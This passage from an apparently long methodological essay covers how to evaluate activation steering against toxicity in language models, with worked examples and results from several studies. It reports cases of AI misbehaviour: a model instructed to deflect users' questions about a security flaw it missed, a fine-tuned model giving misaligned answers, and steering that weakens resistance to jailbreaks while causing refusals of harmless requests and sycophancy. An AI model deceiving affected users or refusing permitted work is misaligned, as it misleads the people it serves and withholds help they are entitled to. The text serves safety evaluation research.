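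Fereidouni and colleagues don't describe a third set, so they apparently chose α on the evaluation prompts. All their methods had the same advantage, so this affects the absolute rates more than the ranking. The ranking becomes less reliable when one method has more settings to search. A method with three adjustable numbers, tried at five values each, has 125 chances of a lucky result, while a method with only α has five. Every method should therefore get the same number of trials.

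The calibration prompts also have to resemble the intended use. The steering strength in *Right Token, Right Time* preserved fluency on its calibration texts, but steering every token of Gemma 2 2B's answers to AlpacaEval instructions raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Those answers were up to twice as long as the continuations in the toxicity test and were sampled at a higher temperature.

### Scores that combine the measures

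A single combined score makes methods easy to rank. One option is the geometric mean, which for three components between 0 and 1 is

G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

| | Non-toxicity | Adherence | Fluency | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced output | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Output with ruined fluency | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The plain average lets high scores for non-toxicity and adherence make up for very low fluency. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so halving fluency multiplies G by 0.79 whether it drops from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.10 to 0.05, and the same is true of the other components. The harmonic mean described earlier penalizes low scores more heavily and gives the second row 0.25.

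The scale of each component matters as much as the formula. If non-toxicity is one minus the toxicity rate, lowering toxicity from 6.5% to 0.5% raises that component from 0.935 to 0.995 and G by only 2%. A fall in fluency from 0.90 to 0.85 would cancel nearly all of that gain. The score then mostly measures quality, even though the method is meant to reduce toxicity.

An evaluator who combines non-toxicity and fluency into one score should compute it for each output before averaging. Suppose half the outputs are fluent insults, which score 0 for non-toxicity and 1 for fluency, and the other half are harmless gibberish, with those scores reversed. Average non-toxicity and average fluency are both 0.5, and so is their geometric mean, even though no output is usable. Taking the geometric mean for each output first gives zero every time. Even a score computed this way can't replace the curve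 of toxicity against quality, because it fixes how much quality a given reduction in toxicity is worth instead of letting readers decide.

### One point per method: ActAdd

Early comparisons usually didn't plot a curve of toxicity against quality. Turner and colleagues gave one toxicity result per model for ActAdd, their 2023 method that uses a single pair of prompts. They also reported two quality measures, disfluency and relevance, which was good practice. Disfluency is perplexity under a GPT-3 model, and relevance is the embedding similarity between prompt and continuation.

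| Method | Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | OPT | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| ActAdd | OPT | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| Prompt | OPT | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| PREADD-D | OPT | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 Medium | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.329 |
| No steering | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| ActAdd | Llama 3 8B | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

PREADD-D and FUDGE change the model's token probabilities. ActAdd has the lowest toxicity on OPT and beats PREADD-D on all three measures, but Turner and colleagues took some figures, including PREADD-D's, from earlier papers. Differences in how each paper measured disfluency could explain part of the gap between ActAdd's 13.8 and PREADD-D's 56.6. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, which also changed over time. FUDGE ran on a much smaller model.

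Llama 3 without steering is almost as low in toxicity as OPT with ActAdd, with less than half the disfluency and higher relevance. Someone free to choose a model would have gained more by switching from OPT to Llama 3 than by steering OPT. On Llama 3, ActAdd lowered toxicity by 5% and relevance by 7%. The results are a useful record of what steering could do at the time, but we can't tell from them whether a weaker or stronger setting would have given a better trade-off between toxicity and quality.

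### PID steering

Nguyen and colleagues borrowed a formula from industrial control systems. Let r_k be the difference between the target and source averages at layer k, measured after steering the earlier layers. Their steering vector for that layer is

u_k = K_p r_k + K_i (r_0 + … + r_(k−1)) + K_d (r_k − r_(k−1))

The first term responds to the current gap, the second grows if the gap persists across layers, and the third dampens sudden changes. The closest competing method is sequential Mean-AcT, which uses only the current gap at each layer. The results are averages over ten runs. Toxicity rates come from the s-nlp classifier and from QVQ-72B-Preview as a judge.

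| Model | Method | Toxicity rate | Judge's toxicity rate | Wikipedia perplexity | Perplexity of outputs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 14.17% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.70% | 14.92 | 6.97 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | PID-AcT | 0.51% | 3.40% | 15.22 | 7.02 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 15.81% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.73% | 9.83 | 5.71 | 64.2 |
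| Llama3-8B | PID-AcT | 0.72% | 4.90% | 9.56 | 6.08 | 64.5 |

On Gemma, PID-AcT has slightly lower toxicity than Mean-AcT but is slightly worse on all three quality measures. It may simply steer more strongly, without improving the trade-off between toxicity and quality. This is plausible because the second term of the formula makes the steering vector longer whenever the gaps at successive layers point the same way. The evidence for PID-AcT is stronger on Llama, where it beats Mean-AcT on toxicity, Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU, though the perplexity of its outputs is higher. As on Gemma, toxicity falls less relative to the unsteered model when measured by the judge (3.2-fold) than when measured by the classifier (about 8-fold).

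Under the limits that Fereidouni and colleagues used, a different method ranks first. PID-AcT doesn't qualify on Gemma because its Wikipedia perplexity is 8.9% above the unsteered level. The best method that qualifies is the version of Mean-AcT that computes each layer's vector independently, which has a toxicity rate of 1.12%. On Llama, PID-AcT exceeds the 5% limit by about half a percentage point. A slightly weaker PID setting might meet both limits and still have the lowest toxicity, but confirming that would require a curve of toxicity against quality across settings.

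### Steering only when toxicity is detected

Steering every output damages text that was never going to be toxic. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by multiplying the steering vector by a gate g, which depends on the current activation:

h ← h + α g(h) v

CAST, one such method, sets g to 1 if the activation is sufficiently aligned with a direction that indicates toxic content, and to 0 otherwise. DSAS sets g to a value between 0 and 1 using a probe, a small classifier that takes the activation as input.

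The first example shows why this can move the whole curve. Suppose steering breaks 35% of the outputs it is applied to, and a quarter of those that would have been toxic stay toxic. Suppose we then add a detector that fires on 90% of the outputs that would have been toxic and 10% of the others.

| | Toxic | Incoherent | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Steering every output | 5 | 35 | 60 |
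| Steering only when the detector fires | 6.5 | 9.1 | 84.4 |

The detector misses two toxic outputs, so toxicity is slightly higher than with constant steering. But the program steers only 26 outputs instead of 100, and there are more usable outputs than without steering. The benefit depends on the detector's accuracy. If it also flags harmless text about minority groups, the loss of quality will be concentrated in that text.

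Fereidouni and colleagues add two more gates, which act separately on each entry of the activation vector. The first keeps only entries that reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. For each entry, they estimate the chance that a random toxic text gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A chance of 0.5 means that the entry carries no information. With 5,000 texts of each kind, the gate keeps an entry only if this chance is below about 0.46 or above about 0.54.

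The second gate models the entry's values on toxic and non-toxic text as two normal distributions, and steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic one. Suppose the toxic average is (3, 1), the non-toxic average is (1, 2) and all the distributions have the same spread. If the current activation is (2.5, 1.8), the gate steers the first entry, which is closer to the toxic average, and leaves the second alone. With α = 1, the result is (0.5, 1.8), whereas ordinary steering would give (0.5, 2.8).

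They call the pair of gates GAPS. These are the lowest toxicity rates within their limits on quality loss:

| Method | Gemma-3: toxicity rate | Gemma-3: Wikipedia perplexity | Gemma-3: MMLU | Qwen-3: toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06% |
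| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32% |

The gates helped in all four comparisons. The largest gain was on Gemma with DSAS, but there the version with GAPS came closer to the allowed limits on both quality measures. The CAST results on Gemma are better matched, since perplexity and MMLU were almost the same with and without GAPS. The full curves also show both conditional methods with lower Wikipedia perplexity than constant steering at the same toxicity, and steering a different layer gave the same pattern. On Qwen, however, all the methods had similar MMLU results over most of the range.

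These quality measures favour conditional steering. Wikipedia articles and exam questions contain little toxicity, so the gates should stay mostly closed on them. The tests therefore show that the method leaves harmless text alone, but not how well the model writes after a hostile prompt, when the gates are open. An evaluator should also score the continuations for fluency and adherence, and report those scores separately for heavily steered outputs.

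### Using the text so far to decide

*Right Token, Right Time* compares rules for choosing which tokens to steer, with the strength fixed and a budget for the share of tokens. Its main method, CLABS, keeps track of whether recent text has been drifting away from the target. If s_t measures how non-toxic the activation at token t looks, in standard deviations from its usual value, CLABS computes

shortfall e_t = 0.75 − s_t

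running average a_t = 0.8 a_(t−1) + 0.2 e_t

probability of steering = p₀ + e_t + 0.2 a_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

and sets p₀ so that the program steers the intended share of tokens. A lasting shortfall keeps the running average high, so it attracts more steering than a brief one.

The history term, a running average, has a fairly small effect. With a budget of half the tokens on Gemma 2 2B, full CLABS lowered the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.21 without the running average and 0.12 when steering at random. The standard deviations were about 0.02. Most of the gain over steering at random therefore came from reading the current activation.

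The steered models also answered 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, once with each of three random seeds. Two LLM judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each answer with the unsteered one. Each cell gives the steered model's win rate under each judge, in that order. A win rate below 50% means that steering made the answers worse.

| Model and target | Every token | CLABS, 20% of tokens | CLABS, 50% | CLABS, 80% |
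|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, less toxicity | 43.2 / 44.9 | 52.5 / 56.4 | 56.2 / 55.6 | 51.0 / 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, less toxicity | 43.1 / 45.6 | 54.5 / 56.3 | 56.3 / 55.4 | 52.1 / 53.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, more fear | 38.4 / 39.6 | 48.7 / 48.9 | 44.6 / 46.2 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, more sadness | 39.0 / 41.2 | 49.6 / 49.8 | 47.1 / 47.6 | 43.8 / 45.3 |

Steering every token reduced answer quality for every target. CLABS didn't reduce quality when the target was lower toxicity, but it did when the target was fear or sadness, and the loss grew with the share of tokens steered. The researchers suggest that adding an emotion makes an answer stray from the question, while reducing toxicity mostly preserves the answer's purpose.

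Win rates slightly above 50% don't show that steering improved the answers, because steering a random 20% of Gemma's tokens also scored 51.0 and 53.2, and the standard deviations are about 2.5 points. A more important limitation is that all the rules used the same steering strength, α. Steering every token at a lower α might have given a similar tradeoff between toxicity and quality. Testing this would show whether choosing the tokens is worth the extra complexity.

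### Controls for a misleading reduction

If a well-tuned instruction such as "write respectfully" lowers toxicity as much as steering does for the same loss of quality, there is little reason to steer. The instruction should get as much tuning as α, on the same held-out prompts. *Right Token, Right Time* tested instructions ranging from one sentence to a list of rules, and kept the one with the lowest held-out toxicity that still produced coherent text. Even so, that instruction's win rates on AlpacaEval were only 42% to 47%.

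Both of those models were base models, so a prompt was likely to do badly. Turner and colleagues' prompt made OPT, another base model, more toxic. Prompting came closer to matching steering when *CircuitSteer* tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On RealToxicityPrompts, the prompt lowered the toxicity score by 0.110, compared with 0.128 for CircuitSteer, and kept perplexity closer to the unsteered level. On the base model Gemma-2-2B, the reductions were 0.053 for the prompt and 0.113 for CircuitSteer. With only 100 test prompts, the small difference on Llama could be due to chance.

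**A random vector of equal size.** The evaluator draws a vector of random numbers z, rescales it to the length of the steering vector v,

random vector = |v| z / |z|

and adds it at the same layer with the same α. If several such vectors lower toxicity about as much as v does, the reduction comes from disturbing the model and not from the direction of v.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random vector may hardly affect anything the model uses and so do little damage. Gemma-3's activations have 2,560 dimensions, and in a space that large the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 0.02. A stricter version of the test lengthens the random vector until it harms fluency as much as v does, then compares toxicity. Another option is to shuffle the toxic and non-toxic labels before computing the difference of means, then rescale the result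 to the length of v.

If the steering vector v points away from toxicity, subtracting it should make the text more toxic. Suppose the unsteered toxicity rate is 20%, adding αv lowers it to 5% and subtracting αv raises it to 26%. The changes are −15 and +6 points. Half their difference, −10.5, estimates the effect of the direction, and half their sum, −4.5, estimates the effect of disturbing the model in general. The split is approximate because the two effects may not be additive. Safety training may also make the model harder to steer towards toxicity, so a missing increase doesn't prove that the vector is useless.

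A fall in toxicity in both steering directions is a much clearer warning. Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, found one in a model that generates protein sequences, where toxicity means that a separate classifier predicts the protein is a toxin. They computed a difference-of-means vector between toxic and non-toxic proteins, then tried adding it to the activations and removing it from them. Adding it should have raised predicted toxicity, but both changes lowered it.

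Both changes also made the sequences less like natural proteins and less likely to fold properly, according to other predictive models. Fernández Burda and colleagues conclude that steering probably disrupted generation in general rather than selectively controlling toxicity. A damaged sequence may no longer look like a toxin to the classifier, just as a row of repeated words doesn't look like an insult. The study shows how damaging the output can improve its toxicity score, but it doesn't show that steering has this effect on ordinary text.

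For every condition, they also generated 300 sequences and scored only the 200 with the lowest perplexity under the original model, to avoid judging implausible ones. In a text experiment, the same filter would discard many of the incoherent outputs before anyone counted them. In the first example, dropping the 35 incoherent outputs would give a toxicity rate of 7.7% and hide the fact that a third of the text was unusable. Anyone who filters outputs should therefore report how many from each condition failed the filter, and compute the share of usable outputs from the full set.

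## From lower toxicity scores to less harm

Suppose a steering method has passed every check so far. The classifier's scores fell, human raters found the text less toxic, the continuations are fluent and on topic, and a random vector didn't have the same effect. It is tempting to conclude that steering has made the model less harmful, but that conclusion depends on four inferences:

1. The lower scores reflect less toxic language.
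2. Toxic language becomes rarer in real use, and not only on the test prompts.
3. Less toxic language means less harm to people.
4. Nothing else about the model has become bad enough to cancel the gain.

Human ratings of the steered text can support the first inference because they show the classifier's bias and the implicit insults it misses. The other three inferences need evidence that most toxicity experiments don't produce.

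### From test prompts to real use

The usual test prompts are half-sentences from the web or requests that have already drawn toxic replies from some model. A chatbot's users mostly ask for other things. The toxicity rate in use is a weighted sum:

toxicity rate in use = sum over kinds of conversation of (share of replies) × (toxicity rate for that kind)

In this invented example, a chatbot writes 100,000 replies with steering and 100,000 without.

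| Kind of conversation | Replies | Toxic without steering | Toxic with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 98,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Angry users | 1,900 | 38 | 19 |
| Deliberate provocation | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 88 | 39 |

A test using only deliberate provocation would show a 75% reduction, but the reduction across all replies is 56%. It would be 40% if nobody deliberately provoked the chatbot.

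The absolute gain is 49 fewer toxic replies in 100,000. If steering also worsened 1% of the answers to ordinary requests, that would mean 980 worse answers, or 20 for every toxic reply prevented. This might still be worthwhile if the toxic replies were vicious and the other answers only slightly clumsier, but a percentage reduction in toxic replies to provocative prompts doesn't show this tradeoff.

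Real conversations also continue after the first reply. Herbster and colleagues steered a model towards honesty over five turns and towards compassion over ten, and both effects lasted. But with a fixed vector, the compassionate replies became less coherent as the conversation went on. The researchers didn't run this multi-turn test for toxicity.

### Base models and deployed chatbots

Companies usually deploy instruction-tuned models, but many toxicity experiments steer base models. Macocco and colleagues found that steering can make a base model write about a concept such as carrots but barely affects the instruction-tuned version. Most of that version's steered continuations were indistinguishable from its unsteered ones. Given the prompt "Imagine a world", an instruction-tuned model was much better at describing a world, but steering did not make it write about the concept.

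The gap was smaller for toxicity, possibly because instruction-tuned models have already learned to avoid insults, and steering away from toxicity pushes them in the same direction. Steering towards carrots conflicts with an instruction to write about something else.

Steering also reduced toxicity more than a simple instruction or further training did, although both were better at adding concepts. So steering may be useful in chatbots even though it failed in the carrot example. But Macocco and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and steering tended to be less effective in larger models. Toxicity was also the only property they tried to remove.

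Herbster and colleagues got much larger effects from two bigger instruction-tuned models. They made each model abusive with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message), then steered it away from toxicity. An LLM judge graded the replies to 42 new prompts from 0 to 100, where 100 means free of toxicity. Two of their three methods are selective, changing only the activations that fall on the toxic side of a boundary.

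| Model | Non-toxic system prompt | Abusive system prompt | Abusive prompt, fixed vector | Abusive prompt, selective steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.2 | 19.6 | 85.0 | 79.0 and 83.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.6 | 20.8 | 86.0 | 92.0 and 93.3 |

Model size therefore does not always prevent steering. Two differences between the studies might explain their contrasting results. Herbster and colleagues built their vectors from the models' own toxic and non-toxic replies, whereas Macocco and colleagues used texts from RealToxicityPrompts. The abusive system prompt also left far more toxicity to remove, and steering only had to restore the model's behaviour under a normal prompt.

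The result is encouraging for a company worried that someone will use the system prompt to make its chatbot abusive, provided the company uses selective steering. With the fixed vector, at the strength in the table, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions lost almost every comparison with its unsteered answers. The result is less relevant to a chatbot with a normal system prompt, which has little toxicity to remove. In either case, the evaluator has to test the chatbot as deployed, with its own system prompt and any filters switched on.

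### Polite harm and harmless rudeness

A toxicity classifier responds mainly to how a text is worded, but harm often depends on what the reader does next. "That chest pain is probably stress, so there's no need to see anyone tonight" is kindly worded, but following the advice could be fatal. A message that tricks a pensioner into sharing bank details can be polite. A model can also support prejudice without using rude words. If a user asks whether it agrees with a hateful statement about a minority, "Yes, I agree" is harmful, but a classifier that receives only the reply can't detect the harm.

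Deception is a good example because researchers have measured it separately from writing quality. In one of Herbster and colleagues' tests, the system prompt tells the model about a mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and orders it to deflect questions. The affected user then asks about the work. Qwen3.6-27B was graded 31 for honesty under this prompt and 94 when the prompt told it to report truthfully. Its coherence grades were almost the same, at 94 and 95. Nothing in the task calls for rudeness, so a toxicity classifier would probably miss most of these evasions.

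Rude words can also be harmless, or even necessary. A novelist needs a villain who insults people, a translator has to translate the swearing, and someone reporting harassment has to quote it. If steering changes a quoted threat in a witness statement to "he spoke to me unkindly", the toxicity score improves but the statement no longer records the threat.

How much a drop in toxicity reduces harm depends on how much the two overlap. Suppose 1,000 replies include 10 that are toxic and harmful, 10 that are toxic but harmless, and 30 that are polite but harmful. Steering makes 16 of the 20 toxic replies polite, including eight of the harmful ones, so toxicity falls by 80%. If those eight were harmful only because of their abusive wording, the number of harmful replies falls from 40 to 32, or by 20%. If they contained dangerous advice that remains in the polite versions, there are still 40 harmful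 replies.

Both outcomes are plausible, but there is some reason to fear the second. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes that steering is powerful for regulating a model's mood but unreliable for enforcing factual constraints. A vector may therefore change the mood of a reply without changing the advice in it.

Even for rude language, there is evidence against the assumption in Perspective's definition that toxicity drives readers away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and other research in which toxic conversations drew more replies. They conclude that the same text can repel some readers and engage others. People who stay may still be harmed, so these findings don't show that toxic posts are harmless. Research on feeds may also not apply to private conversations with a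 chatbot.

### Tests of harmful assistance

Other safety tests give the model a harmful request and grade whether the reply helps with it. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for these graders, counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for it. Tone is not a criterion. The table applies this approach to a hypothetical request for help with a scam.

| Reply | Likely toxicity score | Harmful assistance? |
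|---|---|---|
| A courteous, convincing letter to the victim | Low | Yes |
| The same letter after a warning that fraud is illegal | Low | Yes |
| A refusal that calls the user a parasite | High | No |
| General remarks about good letter writing | Low | No |
| "letter letter letter letter" | Low | No |

The toxicity classifier flags only the rude refusal, one of the three replies that give no help. Replacing it with the courteous letter would improve the toxicity score but make the model more dangerous.

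Repetitive replies need their own label. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tests models on 296 clearly harmful requests and first checks whether each reply gives usable help. If it does, it counts as harmful assistance, even if it also contains warnings or refusal phrases. The other replies count as refusals, repetition or uncertain cases. Because repetitive and uncertain replies stay in the total, the refusal rate and the harmful assistance rate may not add up to 100%.

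This is especially useful for steered models. Suppose harmful assistance falls from 20% to 8% after steering, refusals stay at 78%, and repetitive replies rise from 2% to 14%. The model has become worse at writing but no better at refusing, and some of the broken replies would otherwise have been harmful.

Toxicity and harmful assistance can also change separately. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested how steering a model to refuse less affected its other safety properties. One measure was how often the model agreed with toxic statements about demographic groups, and the effect ranged from severe deterioration in Llama-3.1-8B to almost none in Qwen-2.5-7B. A model can become more willing to help with wrongdoing without becoming more prejudiced in its answers, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

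Some detoxification studies already report both a harm rate and a toxicity score. *SGM* (2025), which works on models that accept images as well as text, reports the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful, with human verification, and a Perspective toxicity score as a complementary measure.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether models' responses to HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, reflect a single underlying tendency to refuse. If they don't, two models with the same average score could be refusing quite different requests. HELM Safety averages HarmBench with four other tests into a single score, which people commonly read as a measure of general safety. Evaluators should report results by type of request, so that a fall in help with one type doesn't hide a rise in help with another, such as fraud.

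### Side effects on other safety properties

A steering vector acts on activations that the model also uses for other purposes. Siu and colleagues measured the consequences in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered refusal, hallucination (making things up) and bias with five methods, and checked 18 datasets for changes in other properties. To summarise the changes, they computed

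side effect = √(mean over the other tests of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average side effect on social behaviours, such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), was over 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Moral judgement and political views changed by similar amounts. Some individual effects were much larger. Some social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. These are the most extreme results from many combinations of model, method and test, so the averages are a better guide to what to expect.

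The averages can also hide a serious problem. If one of ten scores falls by 30 points and the rest stay the same, the formula gives 9.5 points. Squaring the changes also removes their direction, so an improvement in honesty counts the same as an equal decline. Readers need the separate results to know whether a side effect is good or bad.

Reasoning changed least, by less than 2 points in every case. This matters because many steering papers use similar tests to check for damage. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), for example, measures toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and usefulness on seven tests of reasoning and language understanding. A model could pass all seven while becoming more sycophantic or biased.

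Siu and colleagues didn't steer toxicity itself, so we can't use their figures to estimate how large the side effects of a detoxification vector would be. But they found that side effects vary with the model and the method, and that even closely related properties can move in opposite directions. In Qwen, for example, reducing one form of demographic bias could make another worse. Steering only when a detector fired usually reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them.

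The pattern also holds for a much wider range of behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, from concise answers to the handling of safety-sensitive requests. An LLM judge graded every output on all 67 behaviours. In three models, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. Random vectors had almost no effect.

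Most of these side effects were modest. The median significant effect moved the judge's grade by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4 across the whole range of strengths that left the text intact, so a typical setting would move it less. The grades also have limited support from human raters. A second LLM judge agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of the 15 main behaviours.

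The side effects were often asymmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. An evaluator therefore can't infer how a toxicity vector affects honesty from how an honesty vector affects toxicity.

Refusals need particular attention because a model can fail to refuse harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that difference-of-means steering changed how well models resisted attempts to get round their safety training, with larger effects in larger models. It also made them refuse more harmless requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports weaker resistance in Qwen2.5-7B for every behaviour steered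 and every type of attack tested. It also found that the part of a vector that weakens safety appears to be separable from the part that produces the intended change, which would make the damage avoidable.

Researchers disagree about whether comparing a steering vector with the model's internal direction for refusal can predict this damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* cites work that found more damage when the two were more similar, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Their forecasting method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as largest, while always guessing the more common direction was right for 50% to 58%. The method can help choose what to test first, but it is too unreliable to replace testing.

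Successfully correcting one property of a model may still leave the rest of its behaviour poor. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then steered it towards honesty.

| | Before the extra training | After it | After it, steered towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an honesty benchmark | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% |
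| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% |

After steering, the model was more honest than it had been originally, but almost a quarter of its answers were still misaligned. Someone who measured only honesty would have thought steering had fully repaired it. A toxicity score alone could mislead in the same way.

### Why toxicity scores are still useful

Toxicity scores are still useful. A downloadable classifier is cheap and repeatable enough to compare many steering strengths, or to test every new version of a chatbot for a sudden rise in abusive output. Human ratings are too slow and expensive for that.

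The classifier, LLM judge and human raters agreed closely in Macocco and colleagues' experiments, which also supports using the classifier to narrow down a large set of methods before a more expensive test.

Abusive language is itself a harm in many settings. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that online abuse can damage mental health, silence marginalised people and contribute to violence. For a children's tutor, a companion app or a tool that drafts replies to customers, an unprovoked insult may be one of the failures the developer most wants to prevent. A verified fall in toxic language is direct evidence about an important risk in those products. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of a medical chatbot, whose worst mistakes are likely to be politely worded.

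Measures of broader harm aren't necessarily better, because judging whether advice would hurt someone depends on facts about the reader and the situation that the text may not contain. Toxicity is narrower, but people can often recognise it from the words alone.

### Evidence for a stronger claim

To claim that steering makes a chatbot less harmful, an evaluator would need to start with realistic conversations. These should run for several turns and include ordinary requests, frustrated users and deliberate misuse, in roughly known proportions. The evaluator can oversample rare kinds of conversation if they reweight the results, as in the calculation at the start of this section.

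The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning real users to a steered or unsteered chatbot, after testing has shown that both are safe enough to use. Such trials have to be large because toxic replies are rare. An 80% chance of detecting the fall from 88 to 39 toxic replies per 100,000 in the earlier example would require about 41,000 independent replies in each group. Complaints, abandoned conversations and answers to follow-up questions could then show whether the change in language affected users.

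Raters should include people the language targets, and the evaluator should report their ratings separately. Suppose 8 of 10 raters from a targeted group find a reply harmful, but 9 of 90 other raters do. The overall figure is 17%, which hides the 80% among the people most affected. Hartmann and colleagues argue for defining toxicity together with affected communities and recording systematic disagreement between groups instead of averaging their ratings.

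Raters should also judge separately whether a reply looks harmful and whether it would cause harm. For *Membrane* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, three raters judged whether each of 100 requests looked harmful and, separately, whether complying with it would cause real harm. The requests were meant to be harmless, and no majority rated any of them harmful. The same two questions would suit steered replies, where the interesting cases look harmless but would cause harm.

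Finally, the evaluator should measure several kinds of harm on the same model at the same steering strength. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) test toxicity separately from resistance to misuse, excessive refusal, sycophancy, honesty, stereotypes and privacy. They found that improving one area often affected others. For a chatbot, a reasonable minimum would be toxicity, harmful assistance, refusal of harmless requests, truthfulness and bias, plus any risk specific to its use, such as unsafe medical advice.

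These extra tests have to be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose an evaluator runs the 296 harmful requests from *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* once with steering and once without, and the model assists with 5% of them both times. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. Steering could have raised the true rate from 5% to 8% without the test detecting it. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a decline would be unacceptable, and claim that steering is safe on that measure only if the confidence interval rules out a decline that large.
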